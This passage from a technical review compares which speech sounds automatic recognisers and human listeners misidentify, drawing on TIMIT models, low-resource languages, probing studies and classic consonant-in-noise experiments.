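| Fricatives | 19% | 18% | 34% | 29% |
| Affricates | −6% | −30% | 56% | 13% |
| Nasals | 9% | 11% | 42% | 31% |
| Semivowels | 18% | 10% | 30% | 34% |
| Diphthongs | 28% | 27% | 26% | 10% |
| Vowels | 10% | 6% | 9% | 10% |
| All consonants | 14% | 11% | 31% | 31% |
| Vowels and diphthongs | 12% | 9% | 11% | 10% |

The recurrent layers helped diphthongs and fricatives most. Semivowels gained 10% on the test set, slightly less than nasals. Loweimi and colleagues also count semivowels among the classes that benefited most, but the average gain of 18% they cite is from the development set.

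Their explanation is that these classes depend on how the sound changes over time, while a short stretch is enough to identify a vowel. This fits diphthongs, which are defined by a change. It also fits fricatives if duration is included, since a model that can follow the whole hiss can use the greater length of an /s/ to tell it from a /z/. The explanation fits stops less well, because they gained only 8% to 10% even though a closure, a burst and a shift in the next vowel's formants form about as clear a sequence in time as speech contains. Perhaps the convolutional layers already covered enough time to catch a burst and its surroundings.

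The models also differed in their number of convolutional layers, with three in the models without recurrent layers and one in the full models. Some of the gain may therefore come from a different or larger network rather than from its use of context.

The gains from pretraining differ more consistently between consonants and vowels. Pretraining cut consonant errors by about 30% and vowel and diphthong errors by about 10%, on both sets and with all three front ends. Nasals and semivowels, which are sonorants, improved at least as much as fricatives on the test set, so the difference does not separate obstruents from sonorants.

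Loweimi and colleagues suggest that the consonant results reflect the more varied neighbouring sounds in WSJ, and that the vowel results reflect the number of speakers. Formant frequencies depend on the size and shape of a person's vocal tract, so a model needs many voices to learn vowels well, and the WSJ training set has only 284 speakers, compared with 630 in TIMIT.

That comparison of speakers is weaker evidence than it looks. TIMIT's 630 speakers include 168 test speakers, whom a model must not train on, so at most 462 are left for training. The models trained on WSJ first and then on TIMIT, so they learned from up to 746 speakers, about 60% more than with TIMIT alone. Loweimi and colleagues could reply that the amount of speech grew by far more than that, so speaker variety was still relatively scarce. But the results for the semivowels /r/, /l/, /w/ and /y/ weaken this reply, because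 these sounds depend on formants much as vowels do, and their errors fell by more than 30%.

Another possible reason is that the vowel labels are less certain. TIMIT distinguishes many short, unstressed vowels that shade into one another, and a phonetician has to choose a label for each. When Amami and Ellouze compared the hand labels with dictionary pronunciations, they found the vowel of "she" under several different labels. Their list of the main discrepancies has at least one for every vowel but none for /k/ or /g/. Hours of newspaper reading would teach a model little about how MIT's transcribers chose between two similar vowels, so its vowel errors would stop falling sooner. This is also a conjecture. Somebody could test the speaker explanation by pretraining one model on fifty voices and another on several hundred, with the same number of hours for both, and comparing the vowel gains.

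### Whether the confusions come from the sounds or the models

The two confusion clusters hardly change from one model to the next. Adding recurrent layers to the CNN model left the two most common replacements for every class unchanged. After pretraining, the most common replacement stayed the same for every class, but the second most common changed for three classes. One of these was nasals, where the share of substitutions that went to stops rose from 9% to 16%. The 2023 filterbank systems show the same clusters. Loweimi and colleagues conclude that the main confusions reflect similarities between the sounds rather than the design of any one system.

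The conclusion is probably right, but these comparisons support it less than they seem to, because the models share recurrent layers, training recordings, labels and class frequencies. Sinc2Net's filters are also designed to resemble the mel filterbank. If TIMIT's transcribers were inconsistent about some boundary between two sounds, every model would learn from the same inconsistent labels, and the resulting errors would appear to have an acoustic cause. The two top-ranked replacements in an eight-class table are also a coarse measure, since the underlying percentages can change considerably without changing the ranking.

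Evidence from outside this family of models is stronger. The classifier that Amami and Ellouze used has no recurrent layers, and it confused /s/ with "sh" and /z/, and the "th" of "thief" with /f/. It shares the TIMIT labels, though. *PEDBench* tested current models on recordings from outside TIMIT and found that they still struggle to tell "th" from /f/. Lovitt and colleagues found that some, though not all, of their recogniser's confusions on TIMIT correlate with those of human listeners hearing speech in white noise (a steady hiss with equal energy at all frequencies). Human listeners do not share a network design or a training set with a recogniser, so this agreement is the hardest to explain except by the sounds themselves.

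Confusion matrices built from substitutions leave out how often a model recognizes each sound correctly, so they can't show whether easily confused sounds have higher error rates.

### From TIMIT to current recognisers

People speak more carefully when reading prepared sentences into a microphone than when talking to each other. Klom (2021) tested one type of recogniser on both kinds of speech and got a PER of 31.78% on TIMIT and 54.03% on Buckeye, a corpus of informal conversation. The TIMIT figure is about twice what Loweimi and colleagues achieved, so a better model would no doubt have done better on conversation too. Even so, the gap is large enough that TIMIT results should not be assumed to hold for everyday speech. The ranking of the classes might also change. People often weaken or drop stops in casual speech, as in "jus' now" for "just now", and it is hard to predict whether accuracy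 would fall more for stops or for vowels.

About 70% of TIMIT's speakers are men. Women have shorter vocal tracts on average, and therefore higher formants, so the imbalance may affect vowel errors more than errors on /s/ or /t/.

The models also differ from current recognisers in that they are small, were trained on a few hours of labelled speech, sometimes with WSJ added, and output phones. A large recogniser that outputs words has been trained on far more speech and can infer a poorly recognised consonant from the rest of the sentence. Loweimi and colleagues compared their models with wav2vec 2.0 in the 2023 study and in a 2024 version of the raw-waveform study, but in 2026 they still listed applying the full analysis to such models as the next step.

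## Errors of large pretrained recognisers across languages

Most current recognisers learn from far more speech than the models in the TIMIT studies did. Mojarad and Tang (2026) report in *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* that the basic English wav2vec 2.0 was trained on 960 hours of untranscribed audiobooks, and Whisper on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, roughly 65% of it English. Developers can then fine-tune either model (train it further) on a small amount of speech in a new language. If obstruents are inherently hard to recognise, these models should still have trouble with them after all this training, and across many languages.

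### Rare sounds in Archi and Rutul

Archi and Rutul, endangered languages of Daghestan in the Caucasus, have very many consonants. Archi has 16 vowels and, depending on the analysis, 73 to 81 consonants. Many are ordinary consonants with an added feature, such as rounded lips, a narrowed throat or extra length. Others are ejectives, which a speaker makes by closing the larynx and squeezing out the air above it. Linguists call a sound with an added feature marked and one without it plain.

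Akavarapu, Daniel and Jäger (2026) asked in *Hard to Be Heard* whether recognisers do badly on marked sounds because those sounds are complex or because they are rare. They fine-tuned several models on 45 minutes of Archi, read aloud by two trained speakers, and 75 minutes of spontaneous and often noisy Rutul from about 15 speakers. Each test set was seven minutes long. Whisper had a phone error rate of 10.7% on Archi and 25.1% on Rutul, while a wav2vec 2.0 model that outputs phonetic symbols had rates of 13.5% and 22.0%.

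The researchers then scored each phoneme separately with the F1 score, which penalises both missing a phoneme and writing it where it does not belong. With N correct cases, S substitutions, D deletions and I insertions, their definition comes to

F1 = 2N / (2N + 2S + D + I)

A phoneme with seven correct cases, two substitutions, one deletion and one insertion scores 14/20, or 0.70. When the researchers plotted F1 against the logarithm of the number of training examples, most fine-tuned models produced an S-shaped curve. Very rare phonemes scored near zero, the scores then climbed steeply, and common phonemes levelled off. The fitted curve was

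F1 = L / (1 + e^(−k(x − x₀)))

where x is the base-10 logarithm of the count, L is the ceiling, k is the steepness and x₀ is the midpoint of the climb. The midpoints were around 1.6 for Archi and 2.1 for Rutul, which correspond to about 40 and 125 examples. In most cases the curve accounted for 45% to 70% of the variation between phonemes.

Frequency is therefore a rival to any explanation based on class. Suppose a language has a dozen rare ejectives and five common vowels. The average for obstruents will be low even if every ejective scores exactly what its count predicts. Comparing plain sounds with plain sounds removes some of this effect:

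| F1 score | Archi, Whisper | Archi, wav2vec 2.0 | Rutul, Whisper | Rutul, wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain consonants | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Plain vowels | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Ejectives | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Long vowels | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Plain consonants scored higher than plain vowels in both languages, as they did with all eleven fine-tuned systems in the study. The plain consonants include nasals and liquids, so this comparison does not isolate obstruents. Ejectives, however, are all obstruents, and they scored higher than plain vowels in Archi but much lower in Rutul. Frequency might explain this reversal, since the ejective /t'/ occurs 57 times in the Archi test recordings and only 10 times in the Rutul ones. The noisier Rutul recordings may also have contributed. An inherent difficulty with ejectives would not explain it. Long vowels,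 which are sonorants, scored lowest of the four groups in both languages.

The models' errors fit the same explanation. Models often transcribed long or throat-narrowed /i/ as ordinary short /i/, and rounded consonants as their unrounded versions. A model that cannot tell two similar sounds apart makes fewer errors by choosing the more common one, which is usually the plain sound.

### How much frequency explains

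Marked sounds are both complex and rare, so it is hard to tell which property explains the errors. The summary of *Hard to Be Heard* calls data scarcity the better explanation of many errors, but in its conclusion, frequency only predicts the errors as well as complexity does. The data support this weaker claim. Across ten categories of Rutul sounds, Whisper's average F1 fell almost linearly as the number of added features rose (a correlation of −0.92), although the correlation was only −0.44 across the Archi categories. The researchers did not fit a model that included both frequency and complexity, so neither explanation can be ruled out.

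The models without fine-tuning also scored higher on phonemes that were more frequent in the Archi and Rutul training recordings. They had never trained on those recordings, so frequency there cannot have caused the higher scores. The sounds that are common in Archi and Rutul are probably also common in the languages the models did learn from. This may also explain part of the relationship between frequency and score in the fine-tuned models.

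Whisper and the wav2vec 2.0 model also departed from the curve on Archi, scoring far above it on several very rare phonemes. Many of these were variants of a common sound, as long /a/ is of short /a/, so the models may have needed only a few examples to learn the difference. This does not explain the results for rounded /g/ and /k/. Akavarapu and colleagues consider it plausible but unproven that pretraining helped. Neither model showed the effect on Rutul.

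The way a model writes phonemes may also affect its errors. The wav2vec 2.0 model writes a rounded /k/ as k followed by w, so it can represent a rare sound with two familiar symbols. When the researchers gave every phoneme its own symbol, the overall error rate on Archi fell slightly, to 12.2%, but the F1 for long rounded consonants dropped from 0.93 to 0. The test set contains very few of these consonants, with six cases of rounded /g/ and one of rounded /k/, so a single recognised sound can change a score completely.

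Evidence from other languages is weak. *An Empirical Recipe for Universal Phone Recognition* (2026) tested whether a multilingual recogniser does better on languages that resemble its training data. In a collection of 95 languages, better coverage went with lower error, but the correlation was only −0.25 and was not statistically significant. A more direct test would be to remove recordings from the training data until plain /t/ is as rare as an ejective, retrain the model and see whether its score for /t/ falls to the ejective's level.

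### Vowels and consonants in Vietnamese, French and children's speech

Results for Vietnamese are similar and come from far more speech. In *PiDA*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran two recognisers on about 3,000 sentences and sorted the word substitutions by how the wrong word differed from the right one.

| Cause of substitution | PhoWhisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel | 566 | 1,627 |
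| Consonant | 447 | 1,423 |
| Tone | 175 | 388 |

Vowel confusions outnumber consonant confusions by 27% for PhoWhisper, a Vietnamese version of Whisper, and by 14% for wav2vec 2.0. These percentages compare total counts. A Vietnamese syllable has one vowel or diphthong and usually one or two consonants, so there are fewer vowels to confuse, and the gap in error rates is probably larger.

The sorting is flawed because a language model assigned the categories and gave only one label to a word with two differences. The researchers checked the 100 most frequent substitutions by hand and agreed with the model on 94. Their example of a consonant confusion is *sử* ("history") transcribed as *xử* ("execute"). Many northern speakers pronounce the two words identically, so some of the consonant confusions may be spelling mistakes. Excluding those would increase the margin by which vowel confusions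 outnumber consonant confusions.

Vowel errors also harmed machine translation of the transcripts into English more than tone or consonant errors did. Nguyen and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error raised the translation edit rate, roughly the number of corrections needed per 100 words. In a 20-word sentence, one vowel confusion added about 4.9 points, one tone confusion 4.0 and one consonant confusion 3.6. The gap between vowels and consonants is a little over two standard errors if the two estimates are independent. These estimates are for Vietnamese-English translation, and the order could differ for a language whose words depend more on consonants.

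Maisonneuve, Fredouille and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and interpretable speech disorder assessment*, largely removed context by giving a French wav2vec 2.0 classifier only about 127 milliseconds of sound at a time. On read newspaper text, the classifier mistook the consonant in the middle of "measure" for "sh" in 4.6% of cases and confused two nasal vowels in 16.4%. An older and much smaller network had rates of 9% and 20.6%. The newer model thus halved the obstruent confusion but reduced the vowel confusion by only a fifth. Pretraining on newspaper speech also helped consonants more than vowels on TIMIT, but two pairs of French sounds are weak evidence for a general rule.

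The difference in errors between vowels and consonants is small for young children's speech. *BabAR* had a phone error rate of 42.1% on children speaking English, French, Portuguese, German or Spanish.

| Outcome | Consonants | Vowels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64.8% | 60.7% |
| Replaced by a consonant | 13.6% | 3.3% |
| Replaced by a vowel | 4.0% | 22.2% |
| Deleted | 17.6% | 13.9% |

The recogniser deleted more consonants than vowels but misidentified more vowels than consonants. Counting only deletions would have made consonants look weaker, while counting only substitutions would have made vowels look much weaker than they are.

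Some of these errors come from the reference transcripts. People transcribing children's speech agree less about vowels than about consonants, so part of the four-point gap may reflect human disagreement. *PEDBench* measured such disagreement in accented adult English by having trained annotators retranscribe 100 sentences from a public collection. The phone error rate between the new and original transcripts was 18.3%, while the best model's error rate on the full collection was 20.5%. Vowels and voiceless consonants seemed especially ambiguous to the researchers, so the uncertainty about the transcripts extends to obstruents.

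### Results by manner of articulation

None of these comparisons separates obstruents from sonorants, because "consonants" always includes nasals and liquids. Few studies of current models report error rates for stops, fricatives and affricates separately. Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Multilingual Phonological Feature Recognition with Self-Supervised Speech Models*. They fine-tuned a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model on 52 to 56 hours of speech in each of Czech, German, English and Spanish. They then converted its phonemes into features such as "stop", "nasal" or "voiced" and calculated an F1 score for each feature.

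Affricates, which are obstruents but also rare, had the lowest score of any class. The researchers built a second system on the same pretrained model that predicts the features directly instead of deriving them from phonemes, and they gave rare classes extra weight in training. Affricates were among the classes that improved most. Much of their weakness in the first system may therefore come from their rarity, or from the conversion of phonemes into features, rather than from the sounds themselves.

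The relative difficulty of vowels and consonants also changed with the language. These are the first system's scores on recordings similar to its training data:

| F1 score | Czech | German | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel height and backness | 84.5 | 81.4 | 75.9 | 90.1 |
| Consonant place | 85.7 | 84.9 | 77.8 | 80.5 |

Vowels scored slightly lower in three languages and almost ten points higher in Spanish. Spanish has only five vowels, fairly far apart, whereas English has more than a dozen. The consonants that matter most to word recognition also differ between languages. In *Quantifying Consonant Contributions to Word Intelligibility via Acoustic Masking* (2026), rankings of 12 consonants agreed well between two English collections, but the English rankings showed no significant agreement with those for German or Czech.

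On this evidence, no broad class of phonemes is worst everywhere. Vowels do somewhat worse than consonants more often than they do better. Among obstruents, affricates are the best candidate for a consistently weak class, while stops and fricatives do not stand out.

### Confusions that recur

The pattern of errors varies less across languages than the ranking of classes. Recognisers tend to replace a sound with one that differs in a single feature. In *BabAR*, 63.1% of the substitutions for stops were other stops. For nasals, approximants (sounds such as /w/ and /r/) and fricatives, 51% to 56% of substitutions were from the same class. The French classifier's obstruent confusions also involved place, as when /f/ became /s/, or voicing, as when /t/ became /d/.

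Which features a model loses depends on the contrasts in the language. When *BabAR* replaced the nasal vowel /ũ/ with another sound, that sound was plain /u/ 71.4% of the time, much as the Archi models dropped lip rounding and length. *Breaking the Transcription Bottleneck* (2025) found error rates of 30% to 38% for tone, nasality and consonant length in Cicipu, and of 35% to 38% for vowel length in Mocho'. Some of these contrasts belong to vowels and some to consonants, but all of them require a model to detect a fairly subtle addition to a sound it already recognises.

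Recognising the English fricative "th", as in "thief", as /f/ is a long-standing error. On *PEDBench*'s recordings of actors, three current models identified between 87.0% and 96.7% of all phones correctly, but they mistook this "th" for /f/ in 12 to 20 of 54 cases (22% to 37%). This added little to the total number of errors because "th" made up only about 1% of the phones. Most of the remaining errors were vowel substitutions.

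In Bangla, weakness on obstruents seems to depend on the model. Ridoy, Akter and Rahman (2025), in *Adaptability of ASR Models on Low-Resource Language*, examined 500 test sentences and found that Whisper confused "sh" with /s/, and aspirated consonants (those with a puff of breath) with unaspirated ones. Wav2Vec-BERT, a relative of wav2vec 2.0, had more trouble with two kinds of n, which are not obstruents. Its word error rate was about half of Whisper's, 14.4% against 28.9%.

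Several of these confusions may be errors of spelling rather than sound. Bangla has separate letters for "sh" and /s/, and for the two n's, but speakers of the standard language pronounce each pair alike in most words. Whisper's misspelling of *শস্য* ("grain"), for example, uses the wrong letter for what is normally the same sound. The researchers had also reduced the recordings to 8,000 samples a second and then restored the original rate, which removes everything above 4,000 Hz, including much of the hiss that distinguishes /s/ from "sh". The aspiration errors are better evidence of confusion between sounds, because aspiration distinguishes words in Bangla. Ridoy and colleagues give examples but no error rate for each class, so the size of the problem is unknown.

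### Dropped stops in African American English

Sometimes the speaker does not pronounce a stop. English speakers often simplify a group of consonants at the end of a word, so that "test" sounds like "tes". This consonant cluster reduction is widespread and systematic in African American English. Commercial recognisers have had word error rates up to twice as high for speakers of this variety as for other speakers, and an earlier study of wav2vec 2.0 traced a small part of the difference to cluster reduction.

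Mojarad and Tang tested whether the dropped stop leaves any trace inside wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. They used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors while the model stays unchanged. They took 6,760 words from recordings of African American speakers in Washington, DC and Detroit. About half of the words had a reduced ending. For each word, they averaged the vectors covering the final consonants, or the remaining one, at each of the encoder's 12 layers.

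The first probe distinguished reduced endings from full ones with about 70% to 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. The second distinguished words ending in /nt/ from words ending in /nd/. The researchers trained it only on the /n/ of reduced words, where the final stop was gone, and then tested it on full pronunciations. Its accuracy peaked at 93.5% for wav2vec 2.0 and 95% for Whisper. In a control with shuffled labels, accuracy fell to between 46% and 53%. The researchers conclude that the models represent a reduced ending as a variant of the full one and not as a simple deletion.

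The probes show that the vectors contain information about the missing stop, but its source is less clear. Each vector depends on the whole utterance, so the vector for the /n/ of "hand" may also contain information about the word. Mojarad and Tang tested each probe on new speakers but not on new words, and limited each word to 100 examples. The probe may therefore have learned to recognise words ending in /nt/ without any acoustic trace of a /t/. Keeping the training and test words separate would expose this, but shuffling the labels would not. The lower accuracy of the first probe is also hard to interpret, because an automatic aligner classified the endings as reduced or not, and its mistakes would limit the score.

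A probe also cannot show that the recogniser uses the information the probe finds. The experiment did not include Whisper's decoder, which writes the text. Showing use requires altering the internal vectors and checking whether the output changes. *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models* (2026) did this for a different error, in which a multilingual model estimates the language from the whole recording and replaces individual phonemes to fit that estimate. The researchers traced the replacements to a small part of the model's internal representation and found that changing it changed the output. A correction based on a short window of sound reduced the interference by 34% to 69%. In speech that mixes languages, a wrong consonant of any class may therefore result from a wrong estimate of the language.

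## Experiments with noisy and missing sounds, in people and machines

The error counts so far come mostly from fairly clean recordings. To find out which sounds are most affected by damage, experimenters add noise to speech, filter it or cut pieces out, and count the errors again. Unlike the noise in the adversarial experiments, this damage isn't designed to exploit a recogniser's weaknesses. Most of the detailed evidence on single consonants comes from human listeners.

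### The noise level over one sound

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with the power of the noise, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(speech power / noise power)

Experimenters usually calculate the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) over a whole syllable or recording. The local SNR is the ratio for a single sound. Suppose the noise has a constant power of 1, a vowel has a power of 100 and a weak fricative has a power of 1. The vowel's local SNR is 20 dB and the fricative's is 0 dB. If both last equally long, the average speech power is 50.5 and the overall SNR is about 17 dB, which suggests fairly clear speech even though the noise is as strong as the fricative. If the vowel lasts nine times as long as the fricative, the overall SNR rises to 19.5 dB, but the fricative's local SNR is still 0 dB.

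Few experiments match the local SNR of obstruents and vowels, so a finding that noise harms obstruents more may mean only that they are quieter.

### Sixteen consonants in noise

In *An Analysis of Perceptual Confusions Among Some English Consonants*, Miller and Nicely (1955) ran the experiment that most later studies follow. Five women took turns reading nonsense syllables aloud while the other four wrote down what they heard, guessing if necessary. Each syllable was one of 16 consonants followed by the "ah" of "father". Fourteen of the consonants were obstruents (six stops and eight fricatives) and two were the nasals /m/ and /n/. The researchers used white noise at six levels and eleven combinations of filters, and collected 4,000 answers for each condition. Listeners identified 91% of the consonants at an SNR of 12 dB, 72% at 0 dB, 27% at −12 dB and 8% at −18 dB, where guessing alone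 would give about 6%.

Miller and Nicely then asked which properties of the consonants had survived. They described each consonant by five features: voicing, nasality, friction (a hiss or buzz), duration (which separates the long /s/, /z/, "sh" and "zh" from the rest) and place of articulation. Percentages of correct answers are misleading here, because a listener who guesses at random gets nasality right 78% of the time and place only 35%. The researchers therefore measured how much information about each feature got through:

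T = Σ p(i, j) · log₂[ p(i, j) / (p(i) · p(j)) ]

Here i is the value that the talker spoke, such as "voiced", j is the value in the listener's answer, and p(i, j) is how often the two occurred together. If the answers have nothing to do with what the talker said, p(i, j) equals p(i) · p(j), every logarithm is zero and T is zero. Dividing T by its maximum gives the share of the information that reached the listeners:

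| Feature | −12 dB | −6 dB | 0 dB | +6 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicing | 52% | 81% | 95% | 96% |
| Nasality | 49% | 73% | 91% | 100% |
| Friction | 7% | 28% | 62% | 78% |
| Duration | 11% | 31% | 60% | 78% |
| Place | 4% | 16% | 37% | 55% |

Place of articulation needed an SNR 18 dB higher than voicing (6 dB versus −12 dB) to be identified about as accurately. An important cue to place is the second formant, which rises at the start of the vowel after /b/ and falls after /d/ or /g/. After /p/, /t/ and /k/, much of this movement happens during the puff of breath, where it is harder to hear. Parikh and Loizou (2005), in *The influence of noise on vowel and consonant cues*, added babble and speech-shaped noise to vowels and stops, and found that the first formant could be detected more reliably than the second.

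The loss of place leaves more possibilities for obstruents than for nasals. In this test, a listener who hears only that a sound is an unvoiced stop has three consonants to choose from, compared with two for a nasal. But results for the obstruents varied widely. In the confusion matrix for −6 dB, listeners identified "sh" 79% of the time, slightly more often than /m/ (75%) or /n/ (69%). They identified /p/ 34% of the time and the "th" of "thief" only 22%, reporting it more often as /f/ than as "th".

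Miller and Nicely set the SNR by the peak reading of a meter, which came during the vowel, so these noise levels are relative to the vowel. The consonants were weaker, so their local SNRs were lower, by an amount that varied from consonant to consonant. A fricative 20 dB weaker than its vowel, like the one in the example above, would have had a local SNR of roughly −20 dB in the 0 dB condition. Listeners may therefore have recognized "sh" well partly because it is loud.

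Removing high frequencies had much the same effect as adding white noise, which masks high frequencies first because speech is weaker there. When listeners heard only the band from 200 to 600 Hz, they received 83% of the voicing information and 96% of the nasality information, but only 15% of the information about place. Removing low frequencies made the errors almost random. It harmed all the features about equally except duration, which was affected less because long fricatives have a lot of high-frequency energy.

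The researchers tested their account with a version of English that replaced the sixteen consonants with five. For example, /p/ and /k/ became /t/, so "pot" and "cot" both became "tot". Over a good line, the speaker seemed to have a strong accent or a speech defect. When the researchers removed everything above 1,000 Hz, or added noise at about 0 dB, listeners could no longer tell passages in this version from normal speech.

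### More voices and a different noise

Phatak, Lovitt and Allen (2008), in *Consonant confusions in white noise*, repeated the experiment with recordings of 18 talkers and with 24 listeners, one of whom they later excluded. Average scores and most confusions matched those of 1955. The main exception was voicing. Listeners often mistook unvoiced fricatives for voiced ones, such as /s/ for /z/, which was rare in the original experiment. They seldom made the reverse error. The researchers suggest that the women in the 1955 study had become used to each other's voices. *50 Years Late*, by Lovitt and Allen, also reports that the amount of information transmitted for each feature differed significantly in a repeat of the experiment. Voicing in fricatives may therefore be less robust to noise than the table above suggests.

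Recordings of the same consonant also differed widely. Listeners identified one woman's /s/ correctly 90% of the time at −3.6 dB, but another woman's reached 90% only at 4.3 dB, and one man's never did, even without noise. For some recordings, most listeners heard the same wrong consonant at certain noise levels. Researchers who test only one talker could easily mistake a peculiarity of one recording for a property of the sound.

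In an earlier study, *Consonant and vowel confusions in speech-weighted noise*, Phatak and Allen (2007) had combined the same 16 consonants with four vowels. Their noise had roughly the spectrum of average speech, so it was weaker at high frequencies than white noise is. The ranking of the consonants came out quite differently:

| Noise | Fewest errors | Intermediate | Most errors |
|---|---|---|---|
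| White | /m/, /n/ | /p/, /t/, /k/, /d/, /g/, /s/, /z/, "sh", "zh" | /b/, /f/, /v/, both "th" sounds |
| Speech-weighted | /t/, /s/, /z/, "sh", "zh" | /p/, /k/, /d/, /g/, /n/ | /b/, /f/, /v/, both "th" sounds, /m/ |

Whether obstruents are fragile in noise depends on the type of noise. In speech-weighted noise, the five consonants that listeners identified best were all obstruents. Listeners still identified each of them more than half the time at −22 dB, when the vowels were close to inaudible. They identified these consonants better than the vowels at every noise level tested, even though a random guess is right one time in four for vowels and one time in sixteen for consonants. This is mostly because the speech was stronger than the noise above about 2,000 Hz, where the hiss of /s/ and "sh" and the burst of /t/ have much of their energy. White noise covers that region, and the same five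 consonants lost the most when the researchers switched to it.

### What remains when the noise level is matched

The wide effect of the spectrum means that local SNR is best compared frequency by frequency. Phatak and Allen did so with the articulation index (AI), a measure of how much of the speech rises above the noise. Their version divides the spectrum into 20 bands:

AI = (1/20) · Σ min[ ⅓ · log₁₀(1 + r²s²), 1 ]

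For each band, s is the ratio of speech to noise in amplitude, not in decibels, and r corrects for how far the peaks of the speech rise above its average level. An AI near 0 means that noise covers almost everything, and an AI of 1 means that every band is clear. For most consonants, the probability of an error falls exponentially as the index rises:

error = (15/16) · mᴬᴵ

The factor 15/16 is the error rate from guessing among 16 consonants, and m is a constant that is larger for consonants that are harder to identify. Phatak and Allen estimate m at about 0.00002 for the best group in speech-weighted noise, 0.00003 for the intermediate group and 0.01 for the worst. At an AI of 0.3, the formula gives errors of about 4%, 4% and 24%.

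Matching the noise level in this way removes nearly all of the difference between the best and intermediate groups, but the worst group remains about six times as error-prone. Within that group, /m/ is an exception, with a much lower constant than the others. The remaining weak consonants, /b/, /f/, /v/ and the two "th" sounds, are all obstruents made at the lips or teeth. Listeners recognize the other nine obstruents about as well as /n/. This suggests that obstruents are not inherently harder for listeners to recognize in speech-weighted noise.

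When Phatak and colleagues plotted errors in white noise against the articulation index, /m/ and /n/ still had the fewest errors and the same five obstruents still had the most. Nasals thus keep an advantage over obstruents in white noise even after this correction. However, /m/ and /n/ were the only sonorant consonants in the experiment, and a listener who hears that a consonant is nasal has only those two to choose between.

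Part of the weakness of the five obstruents is unrelated to noise. Before their analysis, Phatak and Allen removed 146 of the 896 recordings because listeners misidentified them more than 20% of the time in quiet. Most of the consonant errors in those recordings involved /f/, /v/, /z/ and the two "th" sounds. Keeping the recordings would have widened the remaining gap.

The AI is also an imperfect match for local SNR, because it uses the average spectrum of the whole syllable, including the vowel. A short, faint burst can have a worse local SNR than its AI suggests, so loudness may still explain some of the remaining disadvantage of /b/. Other results also suggest that intensity matters. In a doctoral thesis, Trevino found that the robustness of fricatives to noise correlated significantly with the intensity of their identifying cues, much as earlier work had found for stops. Gordon-Salant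 tested 19 consonants in a babble of voices and found that the consonant's strength relative to the vowel was one of the properties that organised listeners' confusions.

### People and recognisers in the same noise

Machines used to be far worse than people at recognising speech, even in quiet. Lippmann (1997) reviewed comparisons of the two in *Speech recognition by machines and humans* and found that recognisers often made more than ten times as many errors as people on clear read speech. This could have been because people are better at using context, so later researchers tested single consonants, where context helps little.

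Sroka and Braida (2005), in *Human and machine consonant recognition*, measured confusion matrices for listeners and recognisers at several noise levels and filter settings. Phatak and Allen point out that the study used only one talker for each syllable, which matters because recordings of the same consonant differ considerably. In *The Interspeech 2008 consonant challenge*, Cooke and Scharenborg (2008) introduced a shared test of consonants between vowels and noted that listeners did better than recognisers even at this basic level. They asked whether the problem was the description of the sound that recognisers received, the recognisers themselves or a poor fit between the two.

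*Effect of speech-intrinsic variations on human and automatic recognition of spoken phonemes* (2011) reported that a speech recogniser matched human listeners only when its recordings had a signal-to-noise ratio 15 dB higher, which means about 32 times less noise power for the same speech. The researchers also turned the recogniser's input features back into sound and played it to people. From this, they attributed most of the gap between people and the recogniser to the features, which had discarded information that listeners use.

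These recognisers are now old, and newer tests of noise robustness rarely report results for individual speech sounds. *Speech Robust Bench*, by Shah, Solans and colleagues (2025), covers 114 kinds of difficult recording, including speech with environmental noise at SNRs from 10 to 40 dB. Whisper was the most robust model on average. The benchmark measures word errors, which can hide lost consonants. Its noise levels are also mild compared with those in the listening experiments, where people still identified 91% of isolated consonants at 12 dB.

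### Replacing a sound with noise or silence

People can hear a speech sound that is not there, an effect called phonemic restoration. In experiments that Warren published in 1970, listeners perceived a word as complete although noise had replaced one of its sounds. The effect fails when the gap is silent. In 1981 Samuel developed a stricter test, in which listeners had to distinguish a sound with added noise from the same noise alone. Greater difficulty indicated stronger restoration. Restoration was stronger in real words than in invented ones, and strongest for sounds that resembled the noise. It worked best for fricatives and worst for vowels, with nasals and liquids in between.

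Gessinger, Shams and Carson-Berndsen (2025), in *Under the Hood*, looked for something similar inside wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper. They used recordings of 60 long words and 60 invented counterparts, all by one British woman. Each pair had the same stress pattern and the same last two syllables, as in "taxonomy" and "nastonomy". The target sound began the final syllable and was always /m/, /n/, /l/ or the English r, written [ɹ] in phonetic script. The models received each recording in five versions:

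- the clean recording;
- the target with noise of equal strength added, which is a local SNR of 0 dB;
- the target replaced by that noise;
- the target replaced by silence, in a window wide enough to remove most traces of it from the neighbouring sounds;
- the target replaced by silence in a narrower window, which left those traces in place.

The researchers averaged each model's internal vectors over the target sound and gave the result to three probes, one each for place, manner and voicing. They did this at each of wav2vec 2.0's 24 encoder layers and Whisper's 32. The table shows how many of the 60 targets all three probes classified correctly in each model's best layer.

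| Version | wav2vec 2.0, words | wav2vec 2.0, invented words | Whisper, words | Whisper, invented words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Noise added | 51 | 42 | 54 | 55 |
| Replaced by noise | 21 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Replaced by silence, wide | 37 | 22 | 25 | 24 |
| Replaced by silence, narrow | 53 | 48 | 38 | 42 |

Adding noise did the least damage, and replacing the sound with noise did the most. The traces in neighbouring sounds helped considerably. Averaged over all layers of wav2vec 2.0, the probes identified place of articulation about as often with the narrow gap as with the whole sound present under noise. This fits the listening experiments, in which the vowel's formants carried much of the information about place.

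The probes became more accurate from the early to the late layers of both models. The change was largest for manner in Whisper, where the odds of a correct answer rose about 115-fold, compared with 18-fold in wav2vec 2.0. Whisper started lower, so the two models were much closer by the late layers. For voicing, wav2vec 2.0 made most of its gain between the early and middle layers.

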